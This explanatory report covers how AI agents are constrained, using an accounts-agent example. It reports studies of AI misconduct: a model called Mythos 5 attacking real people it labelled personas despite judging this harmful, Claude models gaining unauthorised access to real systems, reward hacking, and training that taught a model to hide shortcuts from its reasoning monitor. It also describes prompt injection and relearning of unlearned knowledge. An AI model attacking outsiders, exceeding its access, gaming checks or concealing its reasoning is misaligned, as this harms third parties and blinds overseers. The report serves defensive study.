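Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in the AISI study *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real. They replayed the incident with simulated tools and no internet access.

When a long run fills the model's context, the harness replaces the earlier text with a summary. The researchers took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They then let the agent continue. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would be harmful and whether it was within the scope of the test.

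After about four insertions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but when it continued the task, it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 insertions. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

An explicit prohibition therefore worked far better than the facts that should have made it unnecessary. But with only 25 samples, the true violation rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that a developer would more often put such a rule in the standing instructions or the user's message, where the model might follow it more reliably. Even so, the observed rate of roughly one violation in eight would be far too high for a rule about payments.

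Mythos 5's reasoning was a poor guide for anyone checking its work. It often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but many human developers use such assistants. A monitor that accepted this kind of justification would let the attack through.

The study also ran eight models through 100 other simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of samples and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 8% or fewer, and two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, never did. The result for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because its reasoning described the tool results as fabricated in 89% of samples. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the low rates for newer Claude models, while AISI can't rule out that these models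 behaved well because they recognised a test.

When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, the main reason in its recorded reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as failing to create an account. Opus 5's recorded reasons mostly concerned harm or the limits of the task. Practical obstacles therefore seem to have prevented more of Mythos 5's attacks than its own restraint did. This finding applies to security challenges. An accounts agent may well behave better, but the company can't safely assume that when it decides which websites the agent can reach.

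### Reviewing the configuration and watching permitted tools

Since the incident, AISI has required staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". A company with an accounts agent can do the equivalent by reviewing the agent's configuration before it starts work. The reviewer lists every tool, key and reachable network address, and removes whatever the task doesn't need.

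Reading the settings isn't enough to confirm that a constraint works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which Claude's prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's first search for such cases covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Trying a connection from inside the agent's environment before the run is much easier than searching transcripts afterwards. In a test copy of the payment system, the reviewer of the accounts agent could also request a payment of £5,001 and a payment to an unlisted account, and confirm that both fail.

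The review needs repeating after each change, such as a new tool, a key with broader permissions or a move to another server. Between changes, one review covers every invoice, so the work doesn't grow with the number of payments.

Such a review will not find harmful uses of permitted tools. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot prevent these cases, such as an attacker tricking an agent into choosing the attacker's product from several valid options. The rule would let the accounts agent pay a registered supplier £1,840 for packaging that never arrived. It would also let the agent pay the same invoice twice, because it takes no account of earlier payments. Looking up a supplier does little damage by itself, so someone checking the agent's work should spend most of their time on payments and outgoing emails, and compare the payments with invoices, orders and delivery records.

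## Behavioural constraints: rules about how the agent acts

Execution constraints can cap the accounts agent's payments and restrict who receives them. The company also wants the agent to pay only when the invoice matches the purchase order, which is a behavioural constraint. The company can write this rule in the agent's instructions, choose a model whose training rewarded that kind of care, or have software check for a match before each payment.

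### Written instructions

Most companies start with the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the model's context. A rule such as "Pay an invoice only if it agrees with the purchase order" takes a minute to write, and the model can apply it to cases nobody listed, such as recognising that "500 cartons, double wall" on an order and "500 DW boxes" on an invoice are the same goods. But this is only a stated constraint, and in the replays of the July 2026 test, even an explicit prohibition sometimes failed.

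The model's provider has written rules too. OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised this document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also updated the chain of command, which explains which instructions apply when they conflict. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. If a clerk tells the accounts agent to skip the comparison because a supplier is getting impatient, the agent should still make it, because the clerk is a user and the company that wrote the system prompt is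 the developer.

OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The Spec is useful for deciding whether a model's behaviour was a fault, but it isn't evidence of how the model behaves.

OpenAI emphasises values because models increasingly face situations that their instructions don't address. That is reasonable, but it makes compliance harder to check, since two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a payment was "faithful to human intent". Examples could help, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and don't show what the Spec requires in difficult cases. Likewise, for a company writing its own prompt, an example in which the invoice includes a £12 delivery charge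 missing from the order would be more useful than one in which a £1,840 order produces an £18,400 invoice.

### Training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scorer gives each attempt a number, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A provider could reward the model for asking about an unusual payment, or penalise it for claiming to have made a check that it skipped. The model then tends to behave as trained even if nobody puts a rule in the prompt. But nobody can read the rule in the weights, so the provider has to test the model to find out what it has learned.

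The scorer can also reward the wrong thing. Suppose it checks for a line in the agent's log stating that the invoice and order agree. Writing the line gets the same score as comparing the two documents and takes less work, so the model may learn to write the line without making the comparison. This is called reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't correct the scorer, but it can test several models on old invoices, including some that don't match their orders, and choose the one that makes the fewest mistakes.

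### A payment rule in AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a small language for rules that software enforces while an agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. For the accounts agent, one might read:

```
rule @hold_mismatched_payment
trigger
  submit_payment
check
  !invoice_matches_order
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

AgentSpec evaluates a rule when its trigger occurs, which can be a proposed action, a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of the task. The check consists of one or more predicates, which are true-or-false tests. If all of them are true, AgentSpec applies the enforcement. The check therefore describes the violation, whereas the Progent rule for the same agent described the permitted case.

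Suppose the order is for £1,840 but the invoice asks for £2,140, and the model misses the difference:

1. The model requests a payment of £2,140. AgentSpec intercepts the request before the payment tool runs and finds the rule triggered by `submit_payment`.
2. AgentSpec runs `invoice_matches_order`, a function that the company's developer has written. The function receives the agent's path, including the invoice text and the order, and returns false. The exclamation mark means "not", so the check is true.
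3. AgentSpec pauses the agent and asks a person to look at the payment. If the person approves, the payment goes ahead. If not, the agent's task ends.

Because the function can read the path, it can compare documents that the payment request doesn't contain. It should take the figures from the tools' results rather than the model's summary of them, or it will repeat any misreading by the model.

AgentSpec can enforce a rule in three other ways. It can stop the agent, carry out a fixed action such as moving the invoice to a queue, or tell the model which rule it has broken and let it choose a different action. The last option, like Progent's default message, leaves the correction to the model.

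### How well hand-written rules worked

Wang, Poskitt and Sun first tested hand-written rules. They gave 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files, to an agent that writes and runs code. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Most of the programs they missed were in two categories where the agent's code did not contain the fault that the instruction had asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58 as harmless, so about one interruption in six was unnecessary.

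With the rules in place, a household robot completed no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories, including one where it had previously completed 79%. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A self-driving system obeyed the traffic rules in all eight test scenarios. Evaluating the predicates took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 25 seconds for an average run of the code agent, so speed is no reason to avoid such checks.

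The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing, so the results measure how well rules catch dangers their author already knows about. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, puts the AgentSpec study in a group with a moderate risk of bias, because these studies used curated tests in few domains and nobody had independently replicated them.

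### From a policy document to exact rules

The only difficult part of the accounts rule is `invoice_matches_order`. A finance manual might say only that the invoice must agree with the order. Suppose the order gives a price of £1,533.33 before VAT and the invoice is for £1,840 including VAT at 20%. A clerk would see that they agree, but a function that compares the two numbers would report a mismatch. The developer must also decide how to handle part deliveries, delivery charges and rounding. Allowing a 2% difference would avoid many pointless holds, but it would also let a supplier overcharge by nearly £37 on this invoice. The manual doesn't settle these questions, so the developer ends up making finance policy, perhaps without noticing.

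Language models can write the rules, but the rules may be too narrow or too broad. Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, and its rules caught 87% of risky programs in cases it hadn't seen. When the requirement was to protect critical configuration files, its rules sometimes covered only the files named in its examples. For driving in fog or rain, it limited the car's speed only in the fast lane. It also turned a vague requirement about pouring liquids safely into a ban on pouring, which would stop a robot from watering a plant.

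It is unclear what share of risky cases o1's rules stopped overall for the household robot. The paper puts it at 95.56%, but gives the same figure for the rules' precision (the share of their alarms that were justified). It also reports a recall of 70.96%, and recall normally means the share of risky cases caught. If that figure is right, the rules missed nearly three in ten risky cases.

All these rules were valid code, but some meant the wrong thing. Dantas and colleagues identify this problem as the main bottleneck in making agents verifiably safe. On one benchmark they cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, kept the meaning of the original. If a requirement is mistranslated, a program can still correctly prove that an agent's plan satisfies the translated version, but the proof doesn't show that the plan meets the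 company's actual requirement.

That range is a poor estimate of how often a payment rule would be mistranslated. A planning problem can involve many objects, starting conditions and goals, while the payment rule has one condition. Newer models may also translate better. Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for the survey's nine principal claims on the GRADE certainty scale. They gave seven claims the lowest grade, Very Low, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. The evidence justifies checking every translated rule, but is too weak to predict how many will be wrong.

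### Turning instructions into Cedar policies

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, try to catch errors in translating written instructions into enforceable rules before those rules take effect. Policy-as-code means writing an organisation's rules in a form that software can enforce. In their system, a language model reads the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the policy document, then drafts rules in Cedar, a language for access rules released by Amazon Web Services. Ordinary software checks the draft for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect. A second language model judges whether the rules match the original text, and the first model revises them. While the agent runs, a separate program applies the finished rules to each tool call.

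The software can't check whether a rule matches the policy's meaning. The second model judges that, and it may misread the policy in the same way as the first.

The test used an 88-rule policy for an agent that works with medical records. Earlier researchers had written enforcement by hand for 23 of the rules. Mondl and colleagues report that their Cedar rules cover more of the policy but give no total. Comments in their published rules divide the policy into 56 points instead, about 17 of which have Cedar rules. Four of the policy's eight sections have no Cedar rules because they concern matters such as how the agent presents itself or explains its clinical reasoning, which would require a classifier to judge the agent's text. Some of the Cedar rules came from the earlier researchers' software because the policy text lacked the necessary details.

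Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs to see what Cedar would have blocked. In 300 runs on ordinary tasks, with the earlier researchers' safeguards in place, the agent broke none of the 23 hand-enforced rules. Cedar would have blocked 167 of these runs, including 85 of the 86 in which the agent tried to write to a patient's record.

They attribute the difference to Cedar's broader coverage. That may be right, but they didn't measure how much legitimate work the agent could still finish, and a system that blocks nearly every write on ordinary tasks isn't usable as it stands. Two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before writing. If nobody was available to confirm in the recorded runs, these rules would have blocked the writes regardless of their content.

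The policy told the agent to retrieve only the information it needed, and the Cedar translation forbids requests for more than 50 records. A reviewer can read that limit, object to it and change it, which is an advantage over a vague sentence in a prompt. But the researchers chose the number 50 themselves, and an agent can fetch 50 irrelevant records without breaking the rule.

The accounts team could test its draft rule by running it on last month's 400 invoices and comparing the results with its clerks' decisions. The rule would be too strict where it held invoices that a clerk paid, and too loose where it passed invoices that a clerk queried. The VAT problem would probably turn up within the first few invoices.

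### When a penalty reaches the model's reasoning

When software can't test whether an agent followed a rule, overseers have to judge its conduct from its records. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can show whether the agent compared the documents or decided not to. *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI research from March 2025, used one language model to read another's written reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT) and look for reward hacking. This could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs, and the monitor could be weaker than the model it monitored.

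A developer whose monitor can spot shortcuts in an agent's reasoning may be tempted to penalise them during training. *CoT Monitoring* found that this could improve an agent when the training pressure was light. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. The run was small, and none of Google's released models came from it. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the figures and is quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

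During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Yet solutions with the characteristics of a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to 46, while the mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone counting suspicious words would have seen a great improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts. A monitor that caught every mentioned shortcut and no others would have had a false-negative rate (the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through) of 11% at the start and 36% at the end.

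In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that the penalty stopped the model from mentioning them, although it comes from one pair of runs. Google cites the case as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

A model's written reasoning can become misleading even when training doesn't penalise it for mentioning shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used a KL penalty, a common way to discourage a model from drifting far from its earlier behaviour. Models trained with this penalty learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

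A constraint on what a model says can therefore remove information that its overseers read. A company can make a similar mistake with a prompt. If it tells its accounts agent to keep suspicions about suppliers out of its notes, in case a supplier sees them, the reviewer won't see those suspicions either. Restricting who can read the notes would be better.

### What people still have to judge

An exact rule can give the wrong result in a particular case, and a person has to catch the error. When AgentSpec holds an invoice because of a £12 delivery charge, the reviewer needs to know whether the company agreed to pay for delivery. Payments that the rule wrongly allows are harder to find because they aren't held for review. If a dishonest employee raises a purchase order the day after a fake invoice arrives, the two documents will match. A reviewer might notice that the order is dated after the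 invoice, but only if reviewers occasionally look at payments that passed the check.

Overseers also have to check whether the agent followed a stated rule. A script can check the matching rule by comparing all 400 payments with their orders each month, without relying on the agent's own account. But if the agent was told to query any invoice that seems to pressure the company into paying quickly, someone has to read the emails to check that it did. If the agent ignored this instruction on four of the month's 400 invoices, a random sample of 40 would include at least one of them only about a third of the time. The reviewer would probably find more by starting with new suppliers, unusually large amounts and invoices that the agent paid within minutes of receiving them.

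## Knowledge constraints: what the model has learned

Suppose the company trains the accounts agent's model further on five years of company email to teach it product names and suppliers' habits. The emails also contain suppliers' bank details. If the model learns them, it may fill in an account number from memory instead of looking it up, and the number may be years out of date. If the company deletes the bank details before training, it imposes a knowledge constraint.

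Deleting a fact from the model's weights doesn't change what the agent reads while it works. When the agent opens an invoice, the account number goes into the model's context, and the model can copy it into a payment request without having learned it. A knowledge constraint covers only the weights, which *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists as one of three places where an agent can get a fact, along with memory kept from earlier runs and tools.

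Developers can filter the training data to keep knowledge out of a model's weights, try to remove it afterwards by unlearning, or train it into a part of the network that they can switch off. Much of the research concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, so researchers often test a constraint by fine-tuning the model (training it a little more) on the missing subject. This test is informative for other models too, because an ability that returns after very little training was probably still in the weights in some form.

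### Filtering: the Deep Ignorance study

To filter training data, a developer removes the documents on an unwanted subject and trains a model from scratch on the rest. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge.

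A language model drew up a list of terms from 24,453 documents on such subjects. Software then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strong filter removed all the flagged documents, which were 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version sent the flagged documents from the final phase to a small classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training did.

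The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights) on 550 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). For comparison, they trained a model on the same amount of unfiltered text.

A model can beat chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model, but not as low as models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts a model's processing of a subject.

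Filtering did not appear to lower overall performance on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests don't detect.

They then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of text on the missing biology, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected only after their initial training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. A company that fine-tunes a model on its invoices could therefore remove some protections by accident.

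These were fairly weak models. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the original test, and they didn't train any of them to follow instructions.

### How durable filtering is

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the Deep Ignorance filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to get than the computing, and note that making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. These positions are compatible, since filtering can be a serious obstacle to someone who lacks the missing material even if it is a minor one to someone who has it.

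Maiwald and colleagues' own experiments support this. They trained protein sequence models on data that excluded viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the excluded sequences restored the lost performance and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model.

More precise filters have a larger effect. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about thirty.

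A developer can also use the removed text to train the model to be worse at the subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) interrupted ordinary training every 50 steps to adjust the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical documents. The table shows how much medical text their models of about a billion parameters then needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

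| Protection | Medical text needed to undo it |
| --- | --- |
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

The twentyfold improvement came with little loss on general text, though the model got somewhat worse at biology. But 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the original training text. The figures aren't directly comparable with the 305 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, because predicting medical papers is a different test from answering questions about them.

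### Unlearning

Unlearning further trains a finished model, changing its weights so that it does worse on a set of material to forget and about as well as before on a set to retain. A common method called RMU pushes the model's internal representation of the unwanted subject towards a random direction. Unlearning takes much less compute than training a new model, and a developer can do it after discovering a problem.

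Models tend to regain much of the unlearned knowledge when retrained. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a test on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model. After modest retraining, the version unlearned with RMU regained about 27 percentage points of accuracy on biology and cybersecurity questions. Some other versions regained little, but only because unlearning had already badly damaged their general abilities. A claim that a model resists relearning therefore needs to be checked against its performance on other tasks.

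In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a small number of relevant examples fully restored unlearned knowledge, while unrelated examples did not. Biology examples could even restore cybersecurity knowledge. Newer methods do better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes an addition to existing methods that reduces how much knowledge returns, even when the models compared had initially unlearned it equally well.

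Forgetting can also introduce errors. Lin and colleagues found that, after unlearning with three common methods, models made up answers instead of declining to answer. If the accounts agent's model had unlearned a supplier's account number, it might invent one, so the company would still need to check every account against the supplier register.

### Capabilities that a developer can switch off

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that adds small modules to each layer of a network, one for each sensitive subject. The developer labels the training data by subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, the virology module is active and always learns from the text, while the shared part of the network learns from it only some of the time. When the model trains on general text, the shared part always learns,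 and a random module is occasionally active so that the network works with or without it. After training, the developer can switch off the virology module and leave the rest running.

Roland and colleagues tested this on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that represented a company's private code. Switching modules off gave about the same results as filtering, and this held after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of the missing subject. GRAM produced the five versions they compared in one training run, while filtering would have required five.

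GRAM also works better than data filtering when labels are poor. When half the training data had no labels, the filtered model was as good at the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, while the GRAM model was as good as one 60% of the way through. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports similar tolerance of labelling errors for a related method. Roland and colleagues haven't tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which matters because agents normally run on models trained this way.

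If a provider hosts a model with removable capabilities, the provider's software controls which modules run, so the lack of a capability is partly an enforced constraint. An overseer then has to know which modules are on for that agent.

### Can a model work out what was left out?

The main objection to knowledge constraints is that a capable model can infer the missing knowledge. Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of this argument in *Limited AGI* (2017). He argued that abilities in a particular domain often follow from more general ones, so a developer can't simply set each ability at a different level.

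In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer further questions about it, although no training document had named it. But Hu, Gao and colleagues found in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) that several models were poor at combining separately learned facts into new ones. Current models may well be better at this than those tested in 2024.

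The difference between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size in Rathi and Radford's models, in Roland and colleagues' models of up to 5 billion parameters, and in the protein models. This suggests that inference doesn't easily fill the gaps left by filtering, because if it did, filtering should matter less as models grow. But the filtered protein models still got better at predicting the effects of viral mutations as they were scaled up, by roughly a third as much as the unfiltered ones.

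*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports less reassuring results for Evo 2, a model of genomes trained without viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. The model's internal activity already contained signals that a simple classifier could use to predict the effects of mutations in human viruses. Within 50 steps, fine-tuning on some species in a viral genus also made the model better at a held-out species from that genus. Getting the same effect across genera was much harder.

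OpenAI reduced the biology data used to train its open-weight gpt-oss models, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that their biology performance was "not off trend". The filter may have missed too much, or the models may have inferred the missing knowledge from the remaining data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes such results hard to interpret.

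Some knowledge is also much easier to infer than other knowledge. A capable model could plausibly work out which fields a bulk payment file needs, but it can't infer a supplier's account number by reasoning about packaging. A model may also be able to recover a missing fact from related facts it retains. If it has lost the packaging's pre-VAT price of £1,533.33 but retains the total of £1,840 and the 20% VAT rate, it can calculate the price. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) uses "deep unlearning" for the stricter goal of making a fact impossible to infer from what remains, and *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) proposes a benchmark that tests for such inferences.

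### When a tool supplies the missing knowledge

An agent can look up what its model never learned unless the company also limits what the agent can retrieve. O'Brien and colleagues gave models trained on filtered data biology questions along with a passage containing the answer, and the models did well. Adding circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use the passage, but no combination of defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

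In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the same problem in agents. They used a common unlearning method to remove knowledge of certain books and public figures from models, then gave the models tools such as web search. Higher scores mean the model recovered more of what it was supposed to forget.

| Setting | Books | Public figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
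| Original model, no tools | 37.9 | 57.7 |
| After unlearning, no tools | 9.7 | 44.6 |
| After unlearning, with tools | 29.8 | 68.6 |

With tools, the unlearned model revealed more about the public figures than the original model had from memory. Chen and colleagues then trained the model not to seek or reveal the forgotten facts, which lowered its score on public figures with tools from 68.6 to 47.5. This helps, but it works more like a behavioural constraint than a knowledge constraint, because the agent can still reach the information.

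O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can supply dangerous information, a person could use the same tool without the model. This is a fair point about a chatbot that only answers questions, but it is less reassuring for an agent, which can act on what it finds without anyone else reading it. The objection is therefore clearly right about tools but only partly supported about inference.

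### Failing to recognise danger

An agent may need to know about something harmful to avoid it. If a developer removed everything about invoice fraud so that a model couldn't commit it, the accounts agent might not recognise a forged letter announcing new bank details.

Rathi and Radford's results suggest that the loss would be partial. Their filtered models could still tell medical text from other text nearly as well as unfiltered ones, but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. When the researchers trained the models to refuse medical questions, the model filtered by token refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The model filtered by document refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

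A chatbot that should refuse to discuss an unfamiliar subject only has to recognise that it is unfamiliar. The accounts agent has a harder task because it has to distinguish genuine changes of bank details from fraudulent ones that look like them. None of these studies tested fraud, but the difficulty with medical subfields suggests that the agent would either miss forgeries or query every change.

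Removing examples of fraud also wouldn't necessarily make the model honest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model sometimes has to understand a harmful behaviour to resist it, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents that a developer can remove. Bank details are better candidates for removal than knowledge of fraud, because the agent can look up the current details when it needs them.

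### Testing before use, and again after changes

A single action can't show whether a knowledge constraint holds. A payment request, for example, doesn't show where its account number came from. If the number appears in none of the material the agent read along its path, the model either learned it in training or made it up. But a year of payments with correctly sourced numbers doesn't show that the old numbers are gone from the model, since those payments may not have required them.

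The company therefore has to test the model before using it. It could ask for the account numbers of suppliers mentioned in the training emails, both directly and by giving the model the start of an old email to continue. It should then repeat the questions with the agent's usual tools and memory. A company that rents a model usually can't run every fine-tuning test itself, so it has to rely partly on the provider's results.

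A pass applies only to the combination tested. The company needs to test again when the provider updates the model, when company staff fine-tune it, or when the agent gains a search tool or a new store of documents. Failures can also be slow and expensive to fix. Revoking the agent's access to a folder takes minutes, but Casper and colleagues warn that a filtering mistake may become apparent only at the end of a long training run, and that the developer may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

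## Information-access constraints: what reaches the agent and where it may go

Information-access constraints apply while the agent works, unlike the filtering of training data. They limit what data enters the model's context and where that data may go from there. The accounts agent needs a supplier's bank details to pay an invoice, but it has no reason to email them to anyone else.

File and mailbox permissions control what an agent can read. Controlling where that information goes is harder, because the model can reword it and mix it with other material. Software that searches outgoing emails for the original text will miss a paraphrase.

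### Giving the agent less to read

Data minimisation means giving the agent only the data its task requires. Safin and Balta point out that access to information limits an agent in practice as much as its tools do, and that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts which data an agent may use. The accounts agent needs one supplier's record at a time, so the company can give it a lookup tool for single records rather than the whole register. An attacker who wants the whole register must then get the agent to make hundreds of lookups, which would stand out in the log.

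Memory between runs needs its own limit. Suppose the agent keeps notes, and a forged invoice leads it to write that the finance director has approved a supplier's new account. A run next week would read the note without the invoice that prompted it. The company can prevent this by starting the agent with an empty context and no notes for every invoice, but the agent then forgets that one supplier always bills delivery separately. As a compromise, the company can let the agent store only fixed fields, such as a delivery charge, in that supplier's record.

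### Following data with labels

Information-flow control labels data and uses the labels to decide which actions to allow. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each piece of data an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces of data is untrusted if any of them was, and only people who may read all of them may read the result.

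Suppose an invoice arrives in an email that also asks the company to send the bank details of its other packaging suppliers to an outside address, and the model falls for it:

1. The mail tool returns the message. The harness labels it untrusted, because anyone can write to the mailbox.
2. The agent looks up the other packaging suppliers. Their records are trusted, but only the accounts team may read them.
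3. The context now contains both the email and the records. The harness can't tell which parts of the context influence the model's output, so whatever the model produces next is untrusted and only for the accounts team.
4. The model requests an email to the outside address. The harness checks whether the request came from a trusted context and whether the recipient may read the contents. Both checks fail.
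5. The harness blocks the email.

Each check catches something the other misses. If the planted text had asked the agent to send the details to someone in the accounts team, the action would have passed the confidentiality check but still failed the integrity check.

The harness doesn't have to recognise the attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves that, in a small programming language for agents, changing untrusted data can't affect any value that tests as trusted, provided the data is labelled correctly.

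Costa and colleagues' method stops an agent from directly copying confidential information, but others may still be able to infer some of it from the agent's actions. If the agent queried an invoice only when a competitor charged less, each query would reveal that the competitor's price was lower, even if the query contained no figures. Preventing this would mean blocking nearly every outward action after the agent had read anything confidential, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

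### Separating the reader from the planner

The accounts agent reads an invoice before every payment, so its context is always untrusted by the time it pays. The integrity check would therefore make the harness block all 400 legitimate payments too.

In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern as a way around this. One model plans the work and requests tool calls but never sees untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The harness stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, which the planner can pass to tools by name without seeing their contents. FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, hides a tool's result only when it would change the labels on the planner's context. It can also force the quarantined model to answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, that leaves little room for a planted instruction.

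For the accounts agent, the quarantined model could choose the matching order from a list of unpaid ones. The payment amount would then come from the order, and the account number from the supplier register. The choice of order is still untrusted because it depends on the invoice, but FIDES lets a company accept untrusted answers if they come from a fixed list. At worst, a forged invoice could then trigger payment of a genuine order to the right supplier, perhaps before the goods arrive.

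### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

In CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, the planner turns the user's request into restricted Python code without seeing any untrusted data (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). An interpreter runs the code, calls the tools, and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks those records against the company's policies to decide whether to allow the call. An invoice can influence whether the program takes its "pay" or "query" branch, but it can't add a step that emails bank details to a stranger.

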